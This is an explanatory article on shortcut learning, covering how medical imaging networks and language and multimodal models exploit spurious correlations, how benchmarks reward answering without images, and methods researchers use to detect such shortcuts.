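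Skewing the training data by sex lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66 at the hospital, from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. Differences in test patients, labels or image quality cannot explain these drops, because both networks in each pair were tested on the same data. On an internal test set with the same skew, a network that recognised only sex would have scored 0.96 at the hospital.

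A perfect correlation is much stronger than most developers would encounter, so these falls represent an extreme case, not a typical one. The hospital's test set also had only 111 patients. Skewing by pacemaker caused no fall, even though the network could recognise pacemakers almost perfectly. Jabbour and colleagues point out that few patients had one, which makes that result imprecise.

A network can therefore recognise a feature without relying on it. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes how researchers at Dartmouth made this point with a deliberately absurd task. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients often ate refried beans or drank beer, and reached AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.73, respectively. When they removed the influence of variables such as the X-ray machine's manufacturer, the networks found other patterns. The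 researchers caution that this shows only the potential for shortcuts in a network trained for a different task.

### How often external performance falls

Individual studies of shortcuts tend to examine cases where researchers suspected one, so systematic reviews give a broader picture. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* reports that a substantial fall meant one of more than 10%.

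Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. The fall was larger than 10% in 17 of the 77 studies, or about a fifth, so the two reviews agree fairly well on how common large falls are. Both reviews' figures cover only externally tested algorithms. Fewer than a third of the studies in the second review had done external testing, and the untested algorithms could be better or worse.

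Some reviews find little difference between studies with and without external validation, but they compare different models instead of the same model in two places. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a February 2026 review of networks that detect macular degeneration in photographs of the eye, found an average sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) of 0.91 in nine studies with external validation and 0.90 in five without. If the models in the first group were better to begin with, the comparison could hide a drop in their sensitivity on external data.

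Performance can also vary widely around the average. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, from September 2026, found an average sensitivity of 0.92 in 20 studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in nine with external validation. But the sensitivity of a new externally tested model would probably fall between 0.32 and 0.99, so a hospital considering such a model could not rely on the average.

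Recent direct comparisons are just as uneven. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, another September 2026 review, lists a model that detects the disease from brain scans, whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital. The AUROC of a model that uses voice recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers left out of training. *Artificial intelligence-based prediction of organ involvement in Sjogren's syndrome*, a 2025 study of biopsy images from patients with the syndrome, reports that most measures fell only slightly on external data, where the AUROC was 0.732.

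Pretraining a network on other images does not guarantee that it will perform well on external data. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT*, also from 2025, compared three ways of predicting from a scan whether a throat tumour carries the virus. The two that used features from pretrained networks reached AUROCs of 0.581 and 0.700 on external data, and the third, which used hand-designed features, reached 0.549. These are specialised models, so the results are weak evidence about the large general-purpose models of 2026.

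### Separating shortcuts from other causes

None of these averages measures the effect of shortcuts alone, because an external test can differ from the internal one in the patients, the labels and the images. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all those from Indiana came from outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Such differences can make an external test easier or harder. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that Yu and colleagues found one external set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward cases. A shortcut could go unnoticed in such a test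 because the easier cases would offset the drop in performance it caused.

Performance can also fall within one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 for patients X-rayed between February 2020 and February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended to January 2022. They then retrained the network on the second set, and separately divided the first set in 200 different ways. If a network trained on the newer X-rays also does poorly on new cases of that kind, those cases are probably harder to classify. If it does much better, something the first network had learned no longer held. Repeating the split shows whether the original 0.76 came from a lucky division of the patients.

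The most informative studies change one cause of the gap and hold the others fixed. Zech and colleagues changed only how pneumonia cases were divided between the training hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the gap almost disappeared, even though their patients, equipment and labels still differed. The correlation between hospital and disease therefore appears to explain most of the gap in that study, unless the other differences happened to cancel out. Researchers cannot make this comparison when every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from another, as in the COVID-19 datasets, because no selection of cases can equalise the rates.

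Similar tests can isolate the other causes. Researchers can check the labels by applying one definition to both datasets, as DeGrave and colleagues did. They can check the mix of patients by reweighting the internal test cases so that age and severity match those at the external hospital. They can check image quality by degrading the internal test images to the external standard and measuring how far the score falls. A gap that remains after all three checks is more likely to come from a shortcut, but unrecorded differences between the patients could still account for part of it.

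## Do language and multimodal benchmarks reward shortcuts in today's large models?

The wording of a benchmark question can reveal its answer, much as a marker in the corner of an X-ray can reveal the hospital. Researchers look for such clues with blind tests. They withhold input that a model is supposed to need, such as the image in a question about an image, and check whether the model still does better than chance.

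### Classifiers that saw half of the input

Some of the best-known blind tests concern natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues separately trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, and both groups' classifiers did much better than this baseline. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns that Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artifacts, such as negation in contradictions.

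These results showed that the data contained clues, but not that a model given both sentences would rely on them. McCoy and colleagues (2019) tested this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple heuristics give the wrong answer. One heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. It works for "The judge and the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept", but fails for "The lawyer was helped by the judge" and "The lawyer helped the judge". Models that scored well on ordinary tests often failed on pairs where the heuristic gave the wrong answer.

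### A news corpus on which 99% accuracy is common

Classifiers that separate fake from real news in one popular corpus often score above 98%, although judging whether a story is true usually requires outside evidence. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined what those scores reflect. The corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from the Reuters news agency, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The classes therefore differ in publisher as well as truthfulness, so a classifier can score well by recognising Reuters.

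Verma gave one classifier only each article's subject label, without the text, and it got a perfect F1 score of 1.000. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged.) Genuine articles carry only the labels "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while fake articles carry six others.

Removing the obvious clues barely affected classifiers that use the text. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and after an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occur in the training set. When Verma deleted the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, the F1 score of a simple linear classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left a score of 0.926. The publishers' styles evidently differ in so many small ways that deleting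 particular words would not hide the difference.

Verma then trained the classifier on articles with some subject labels and tested it on articles with others. F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. When Verma restored the usual mix of real and fake articles, F1 was 0.9427, so most of the drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the new test. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, beat the linear classifier on the random split (0.9993) but did much worse on new subjects. Its F1 there was 0.689 even at the usual mix, despite a validation score of 0.9995.

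On LIAR, a collection of short political claims that fact-checkers have rated, all the classifiers had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. Verma calls this the decisive test. The classifiers had learned almost nothing that helps on LIAR, but its claims also differ from news articles in length and form, so a model with some real skill at judging articles might fail on them too.

### What takes the place of the split

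A developer splits the fake-news corpus into training and test sets, so both contain the same correlation. For large language models and multimodal models (which take images, video or sound as well as text), developers pretrain on text and images from much of the web, while other people write the benchmarks and often release only test questions. The test questions therefore don't come from the same distribution as the training data, and the i.i.d. assumption fails.

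A shortcut can inflate a benchmark score even without a train-test split. A model that follows a question's text alone is right when the text points to the correct answer (an aligned case) and wrong when it points to an incorrect one (a conflicting case). Its score therefore overstates its accuracy on any population where aligned cases are less common than in the benchmark. The inflation depends on which patterns the benchmark shares with the web data used for training.

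Some of these patterns are facts about the world. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual dimensions of refrigerators. Other patterns come from the habits of question writers, who may make the correct option longer or more precise than the rest. The web data may also include a benchmark's public training set, questions made with the same templates, or the test questions themselves (contamination).

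Training data made with a benchmark's own templates can have much the same effect as the development half of a random split. Brown and colleagues showed this with VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about filmed rooms, such as how many chairs a room contains or how large it is. They further trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model that processes video, on 10,000 questions made with the same templates from other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. When they withheld the video, its score rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7. A developer who checked only the score with video might have credited the whole gain to better spatial reasoning.

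### Benchmark scores without the images

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford ran blind tests, reported in *Mirage*, on four of the strongest models of 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model the usual prompt, which refers to an image, but left out the image and did not mention that it was missing. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge and video (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM).

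For each model and benchmark, they divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

The models' explanations did not reveal whether an image was present, so a detailed description of an image is poor evidence that a model used one. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported the number on a Texas licence plate although it had been given no photograph.

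### Allowing for chance

The ratio overstates how well a model can do without the images, because guessing alone earns some of the score. On a four-option test, a model that guesses gets 25%. If it gets 60% with the images, the ratio is 25/60, or 42%, even though the text gave it no help.

A simple correction assumes that a model works out the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among K options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/K. If b is the accuracy without images and s the accuracy with them, the share worked out without images, divided by the share worked out with them, is

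(b − 1/K) / (s − 1/K)

In the example, this is 0, as it should be. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, which is enough to compute both ratios. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options (A to E), so chance is 20%. The version of MMMU-Pro they used has four, so chance is 25%.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
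|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
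| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers the range from 47–75% to 25–64%. It matters even more for VQA-RAD, which consists of yes/no questions. A model that scores 80% on such questions with images and guesses without them has a ratio of 62.5%, so the format alone could explain part of why medical benchmarks had the highest ratios.

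The counts also contradict Asadi and colleagues' claim that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the further accuracy that images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but images mattered more for this model than the headline suggests.

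Even after the correction, the blind scores are well above chance. The first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove questions that text-only models could answer, yet the three models still got 45–50% of the remaining questions right without images. Filtering with one year's models evidently does not remove all the questions that later models can answer from text alone.

### How a prompt changes a blind score

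Blind accuracy also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that the models use hidden patterns in the benchmark only when they answer as if they had an image. If so, researchers who ask models to guess will underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image. But the added instruction also told the model to write out its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. The experiment shows that scores without images depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show why.

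They also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that the model had learned patterns specific to each benchmark, from public training sets or from test questions that had leaked into its pretraining data.

Refusals can also lower a blind score. When Brown and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without images, they counted replies that named no option as wrong, and most of those replies were refusals. A model that refuses more often would therefore score lower even if the text helped it just as much.

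### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model to find out how much a benchmark's text could reveal. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions include whether a finding is present and where it is. The benchmark has a public training set and a private test set.

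They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the benchmark's questions. They trained it on 100,000 of the public training questions, with the images removed. On the private test set, it outperformed every large multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

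Any pattern in the wording of ReXVQA's training questions also appears in its test questions, as it would across the two halves of a random split. Keeping the test questions private prevents a model from memorising them but doesn't remove the pattern.

The comparison with radiologists and other models is less informative because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the benchmark, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. The experiment shows that a high score on ReXVQA is possible without reading X-rays, but not that the large models got their scores that way. Their lower scores suggest that they had learned the patterns less fully.

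### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 23% to 26% of the questions on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Accuracy with images was lower on the remaining questions, and it fell most sharply on MicroVQA, where GPT-5.1 went from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%.

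These low scores do not measure visual ability either, because the filter deletes questions that models guess correctly by luck as well as those that the text gives away. If three models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of them, and the filter would delete those questions. With five options, it would delete 49%.

The filter also leaves only questions that every model answered incorrectly when blind. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score 0% on them, which is how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from random guessing. The original benchmark has too many aligned questions to measure visual ability, while the cleaned one has none for the models used in the cleaning. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare those models with each other.

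Some comparisons between models did change. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.1 points behind. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 2.0 behind. Both final differences could be due to chance, since only 428 and 514 questions remained. The loss of the 8-point lead is better evidence that the original score overstated a difference in visual ability.

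### Training a blind model on the test set

An ordinary blind test shows what a model can already answer without images, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. Most multimodal benchmarks have no training set that could be used to measure this. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest that designers audit a benchmark before release by training a blind model on its test set, a method called the Test-set Stress-Test.

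The method applies five-fold cross-validation to the test questions. In each round, the designer trains a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the five parts and tests it on the fifth, so every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. For numerical questions, the score depends on how close the model's number is to the correct answer.

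Subtracting the same model's score before this training separates what it already knew from what it learned from the other test questions. The table gives these scores and the gains, which Brown and colleagues computed before rounding. The last column gives the blind accuracy of GPT-4o (August 2024 version) on multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
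|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both use questions generated from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

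The extra training reveals a difference in soundness between MMStar and VSI-Bench that an ordinary blind test would have missed. MMStar's designers chose questions meant to require images, partly by discarding those that language models could answer blind. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its scores by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

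The probe learns from the correct answers to other test questions, which a model under evaluation does not normally see, so a large gain does not mean that leaderboard models use these patterns. Still, the experiment with LLaVA-Video-7B shows that the risk is real, since training on questions from the same templates was enough to raise its blind score.

A small gain is also hard to interpret. On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, each round leaves fewer than 700 multiple-choice questions to learn from, compared with about 4,100 on VSI-Bench, and a larger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The result also depends on the measure, since the gain on MMMU was 5.4 points instead of −0.7 when the score counted only whether the model's top choice was correct.

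### A version of VSI-Bench with fewer patterns

Brown and colleagues used what they had learned to prune VSI-Bench. They wrote filters for each type of question to remove, for example, questions about objects close to the average size for their category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

They then retested the LLaVA-Video-7B model that they had trained on questions from the same templates. Without the video, its score fell from 44.7 on the original benchmark to 32.0 on the pruned one; with the video, it fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gain from the video therefore rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they instead deleted the same number of questions at random, the gain stayed at 12.4 on average, so the increase came from which questions the filters removed.

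For Cambrian-S, a model designed for spatial reasoning in video, pruning increased the difference from 19.2 to 26.0 points, while random deletion increased it only to 19.4. The difference did not grow much for the other models tested, which had lower blind scores before pruning. Pruning thus has the most effect on models that have learned the benchmark's patterns.

The pruned benchmark also tests a somewhat different set of skills, because the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, and do not recommend simply substituting it for the original.

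### Knowledge or an artifact of the benchmark?

On MMMU, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, although the probe found almost no patterns to learn there. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Consistent with this explanation, when they compared three sizes of the open model LLaVA-OneVision, scores without images rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. Larger language models generally retain more facts, but there is no particular reason for those facts to include that the answer to a counting question in VSI-Bench is usually "2".

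Contamination would produce similar results on MMMU, because remembering the answer to one question does not help with others, and a larger model may remember more. The Test-set Stress-Test therefore cannot distinguish knowledge of a subject from memory of the test.

Whether reliance on knowledge is a shortcut depends on the target population, as it does for a correlated feature in medicine. Dishwashers vary little in size, so a model that gives the usual size without measuring the one in the video will be about right in most real kitchens. The benchmark score therefore overstates its accuracy there only slightly. Answering "2" to counting questions may not work as well outside VSI-Bench, because nothing suggests that the objects people want to count come in pairs as often as they do in the benchmark. A test of whether a model can measure objects from video would need to remove both patterns,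 since either one lets a model pass without measuring anything.

The clearest case of an artifact is patterns in the answer options. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. One task is to choose the correct description of the inconsistency from four options. The question is always worded the same way, so a model that isn't shown the paper can get information only from the options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose correctly 57.6% of the time without the paper, compared with 25% for guessing.

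Selch and colleagues traced part of this to the length, position and phrasing of the options. Editing the wrong options did not solve the problem, so they used a language model to rewrite all the options in a fixed format with separate fields for the evidence and the claim. This cut the blind accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 57.6% to 34.0%, removing nearly three-quarters of its margin over the 25% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also drafted the original options, which people then corrected, so it may have been unusually good at spotting the correct one.

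Text-only benchmarks have the same weakness. Selch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which a model given only the answer options scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Selch and colleagues add that using language models to write the wrong options, as benchmark designers now often do, can worsen the patterns that make this possible.

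### Does a model ignore an image that it could do without?

A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, give the example of a question about a sidewalk's colour. The wording and answer options favour "gray", and the photograph shows the same colour, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the text or the image. A photograph of a sidewalk painted blue would show which it used, because the text and the image would then point to different answers.

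Zhang and colleagues sort questions by the evidence that each one needs. Their method estimates the probability of a correct answer under four conditions: with neither text nor image (p₀), with the image alone (pᵥ), with the text alone (pₜ) and with both (pᵥₜ). They use these probabilities to compute four scores:

- either one is enough: min(pᵥ, pₜ) − p₀
- mainly the image: pᵥ − max(pₜ, p₀)
- mainly the text: pₜ − max(pᵥ, p₀)
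- both are needed together: pᵥₜ − max(pᵥ, pₜ)

Suppose the probabilities for one question are 0.25 with neither text nor image, 0.30 with the image alone, 0.35 with the text alone and 0.90 with both. The score for combining text and image is 0.55 and no other score exceeds 0.05, so the question mostly tests whether a model can combine the two. If the text alone gave 0.85, the score for combining them would be 0.05 and the score for text would be 0.55. A benchmark of such questions would barely test vision. However, these scores describe the question, not how a particular model answers it when given both text and image.

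Damaging the images gives more direct evidence about the models. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 14 models on 273 multiple-choice items that combine text, sound, and images or video. Some tests removed some of these inputs, and others degraded them. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models in per cent. "Text only" includes the text that accompanies an item, and "images removed" leaves the text and the sound.

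| Model | All inputs | Question and options only | Text only | Images removed | Heavy noise in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 34.5 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4 | 32.8 | 43.2 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 37.8 | 43.1 | 58.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 57.8 | 58.8 |

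Heavy noise in the images lowered the accuracy of all 14 models by 3.3 to 15.7 points, so the models were using the images at least some of the time.

The results also show why a model that keeps most of its accuracy without images is not necessarily relying on shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 84% of its accuracy when Kang and colleagues removed the images, more than the average in *Mirage*. But its accuracy fell to 40.8% when it had only the text, so most of what it kept depended on the sound, and speech in a recording is legitimate evidence about what is happening in it.

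### Why the two studies differ

Text explains less of the performance in the study by Kang and colleagues than in *Mirage*, but how much less depends on how chance is accounted for. With no correction for chance, the 14 models kept 45% to 70% of their accuracy when given only text. If chance is 25%, as on four-option questions, text accounts for 18% to 53% of the accuracy above chance, and for less than half in 13 of the 14 models. That share is 7% to 26% when models are given only the question and its options, which is closer to the test in *Mirage*.

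Two models appear in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. On the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 57–64% of its above-chance accuracy without images. On Kang and colleagues' items, it kept 22% when given only the question and options, and 29% when given all the text. Gemini 3 Pro kept 25–35% in the first study, and 14% and 32% in the same two conditions in the second.

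The most likely reason is how Kang and colleagues chose their items. Annotators checked 300 candidates and rejected any whose text gave away the answer or that drew evidence from fewer than two kinds of input. The lower figures suggest that careful selection can make text much less useful, so they do not refute *Mirage*, which studied benchmarks as people commonly use them. With only 273 items, each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to about 6 points.

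### Blind scores of newer models

Blind scores can go out of date quickly, and they do not always rise with newer models. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.8 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images and 5.3 points higher with them. This fits a model that relies more on images, although declining more questions when images are missing would also lower the blind score.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is one of the most recent models in the August 2026 study. It scored 29.3% with only the question and options, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option items, and 39.1% with all the text, clearly above chance. None of the blind scores above comes from a model released after August 2026. A later model may have learned from newer web data that includes the benchmarks, their training sets or published discussions of their answers, so its developers would have to rerun the blind test on the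 same questions to know how much of its score it could get from the text alone.

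## How can a shortcut be found?

A blind test shows whether a model can do without a whole input, such as the image, but not which feature the model relies on instead. Methods for identifying that feature differ mainly in how much the investigator must know in advance. Some test a feature that someone already suspects, some require knowing only which part of the input ought to matter, and a few require no prior suspicion.

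### Changing, comparing or isolating a suspected feature

The most direct test is to change only the suspected feature and see whether the predictions change. *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) describes such an experiment by Winkler and colleagues, who tested a skin cancer network on images of suspicious moles with and without the marks that doctors sometimes draw on the skin. The network gave significantly higher probabilities of cancer when the marks were present.

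Such an edit proves that the output depends on the feature in the edited cases, if nothing else changed. But erasing a line of ink also leaves a patch of retouched skin, which could affect the output by itself. In their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues controlled for this by also swapping random patches of the same size as the left/right markers. These swaps generally had much less effect than swapping the markers. An edit can't prove that the feature is spurious, since erasing the mole would also change the predictions.

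Comparing accuracy on aligned and conflicting cases requires a record of which cases have the feature, but no editing. However, conflicting cases may be harder for other reasons, so a gap in accuracy is weaker evidence of reliance on the feature than a change caused by an edit.

An investigator can also train a new model on the suspected feature alone, as Verma did with the subject labels of news articles. This tests the data rather than the original model, which can't be using those labels if it never receives them.

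### Detecting contrast and sharpness in X-rays

Some features are hard to isolate because they affect every pixel. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied the contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays, which vary with the machine and its settings. They took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormality, randomly split them in half, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. They then trained networks, which they call shortcut detectives, to tell the halves apart. Because neither half contained disease, the networks could learn only the altered property.

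The researchers checked each detective on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months, so they assumed that neither property was correlated with the diagnosis. The AUROC should then be about 0.5, and detectives built on five architectures scored between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered all the positive images or all the negative ones, every detective separated the two classes perfectly.

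The detectives therefore found every planted shortcut. But the test was easy, because the researchers added each shortcut to every image in a class, using the same procedure as in training. Weaker or partial correlations could be harder to detect.

On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, the AUROC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, both values were between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on an internal test but 0.57 to 0.61 on these three collections. A network trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 externally. The drop for COVIDx is consistent with a shortcut, although other differences between its sources could have contributed.

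The number of false alarms depends on the threshold the investigator chooses. Zhang and colleagues say that an AUROC significantly different from 0.50 indicates a shortcut. By that rule, their own reference data would be flagged as containing a shortcut, because one sharpness detective scored 0.56 on it (95% interval 0.56 to 0.57). In practice, they treated data with values this close to 0.50 as free of shortcuts, but they gave no cut-off.

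### Decoding an attribute, and testing whether it matters

Researchers often investigate a trained network by decoding an attribute, such as the patient's age, from its internal features. They freeze the network and train a new linear predictor to recover the attribute from those features. If this works, the features contain information about age, but the network's diagnosis need not depend on it. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, one that tracks fluid around the lungs and one that tracks age, and gives the second a weight of zero. The predictor can recover age from the second number, but changing that number would not change the diagnosis.

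Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, vary how much information about an attribute the network contains and check whether its fairness varies too. Age can be legitimate evidence of disease, so they count its influence as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their main example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs (effusion) in the NIH chest X-rays. The test has five steps:

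1. Train the network to make the diagnosis.
2. Decode age from its features and record the average error. The error was 11.9 years for ordinary networks, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age.
3. Measure how the error rates change with age. One logistic regression relates age to the share of ill patients whom the network detects, and another relates age to the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags. The mean size of the two age coefficients is the unfairness score. A score of 0 means no trend, and 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of age.
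4. Train many more versions with a second output that predicts age from the same features. Multiply the gradient from this output by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor trains those layers to keep information about age, and a negative one trains them to discard it. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors with five training runs each, which gave 125 networks.
5. Correlate the decoding error with the unfairness score across the networks, leaving out those that diagnose poorly. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age tend to be fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

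Brown and colleagues checked the test by making two versions of the training data, one with a wider age gap between patients with and without effusion and one in which the two groups' ages matched. They also applied the test to a dermatology network that recognises acne, which is far more common in younger patients.

| Diagnosis and training data | Difference in average age | Correlation | p-value |
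|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, ages matched | about 0 years | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

As expected, the test found a strong correlation in the dataset where the researchers had widened the gap and no significant correlation in the one where they had removed it. Decoding alone would not have distinguished the two. Networks with a decoding error between 8.5 and 9.5 years contained about the same amount of information about age, but their average unfairness score was 24 times as high with the wider gap (0.0384) as with matched ages (0.0016).

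Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race in networks that detect enlarged hearts in the CheXpert X-rays. Networks from which race was easier to decode tended to be less fair (correlation 0.469), and some of the fairer ones diagnosed as accurately as the original network.

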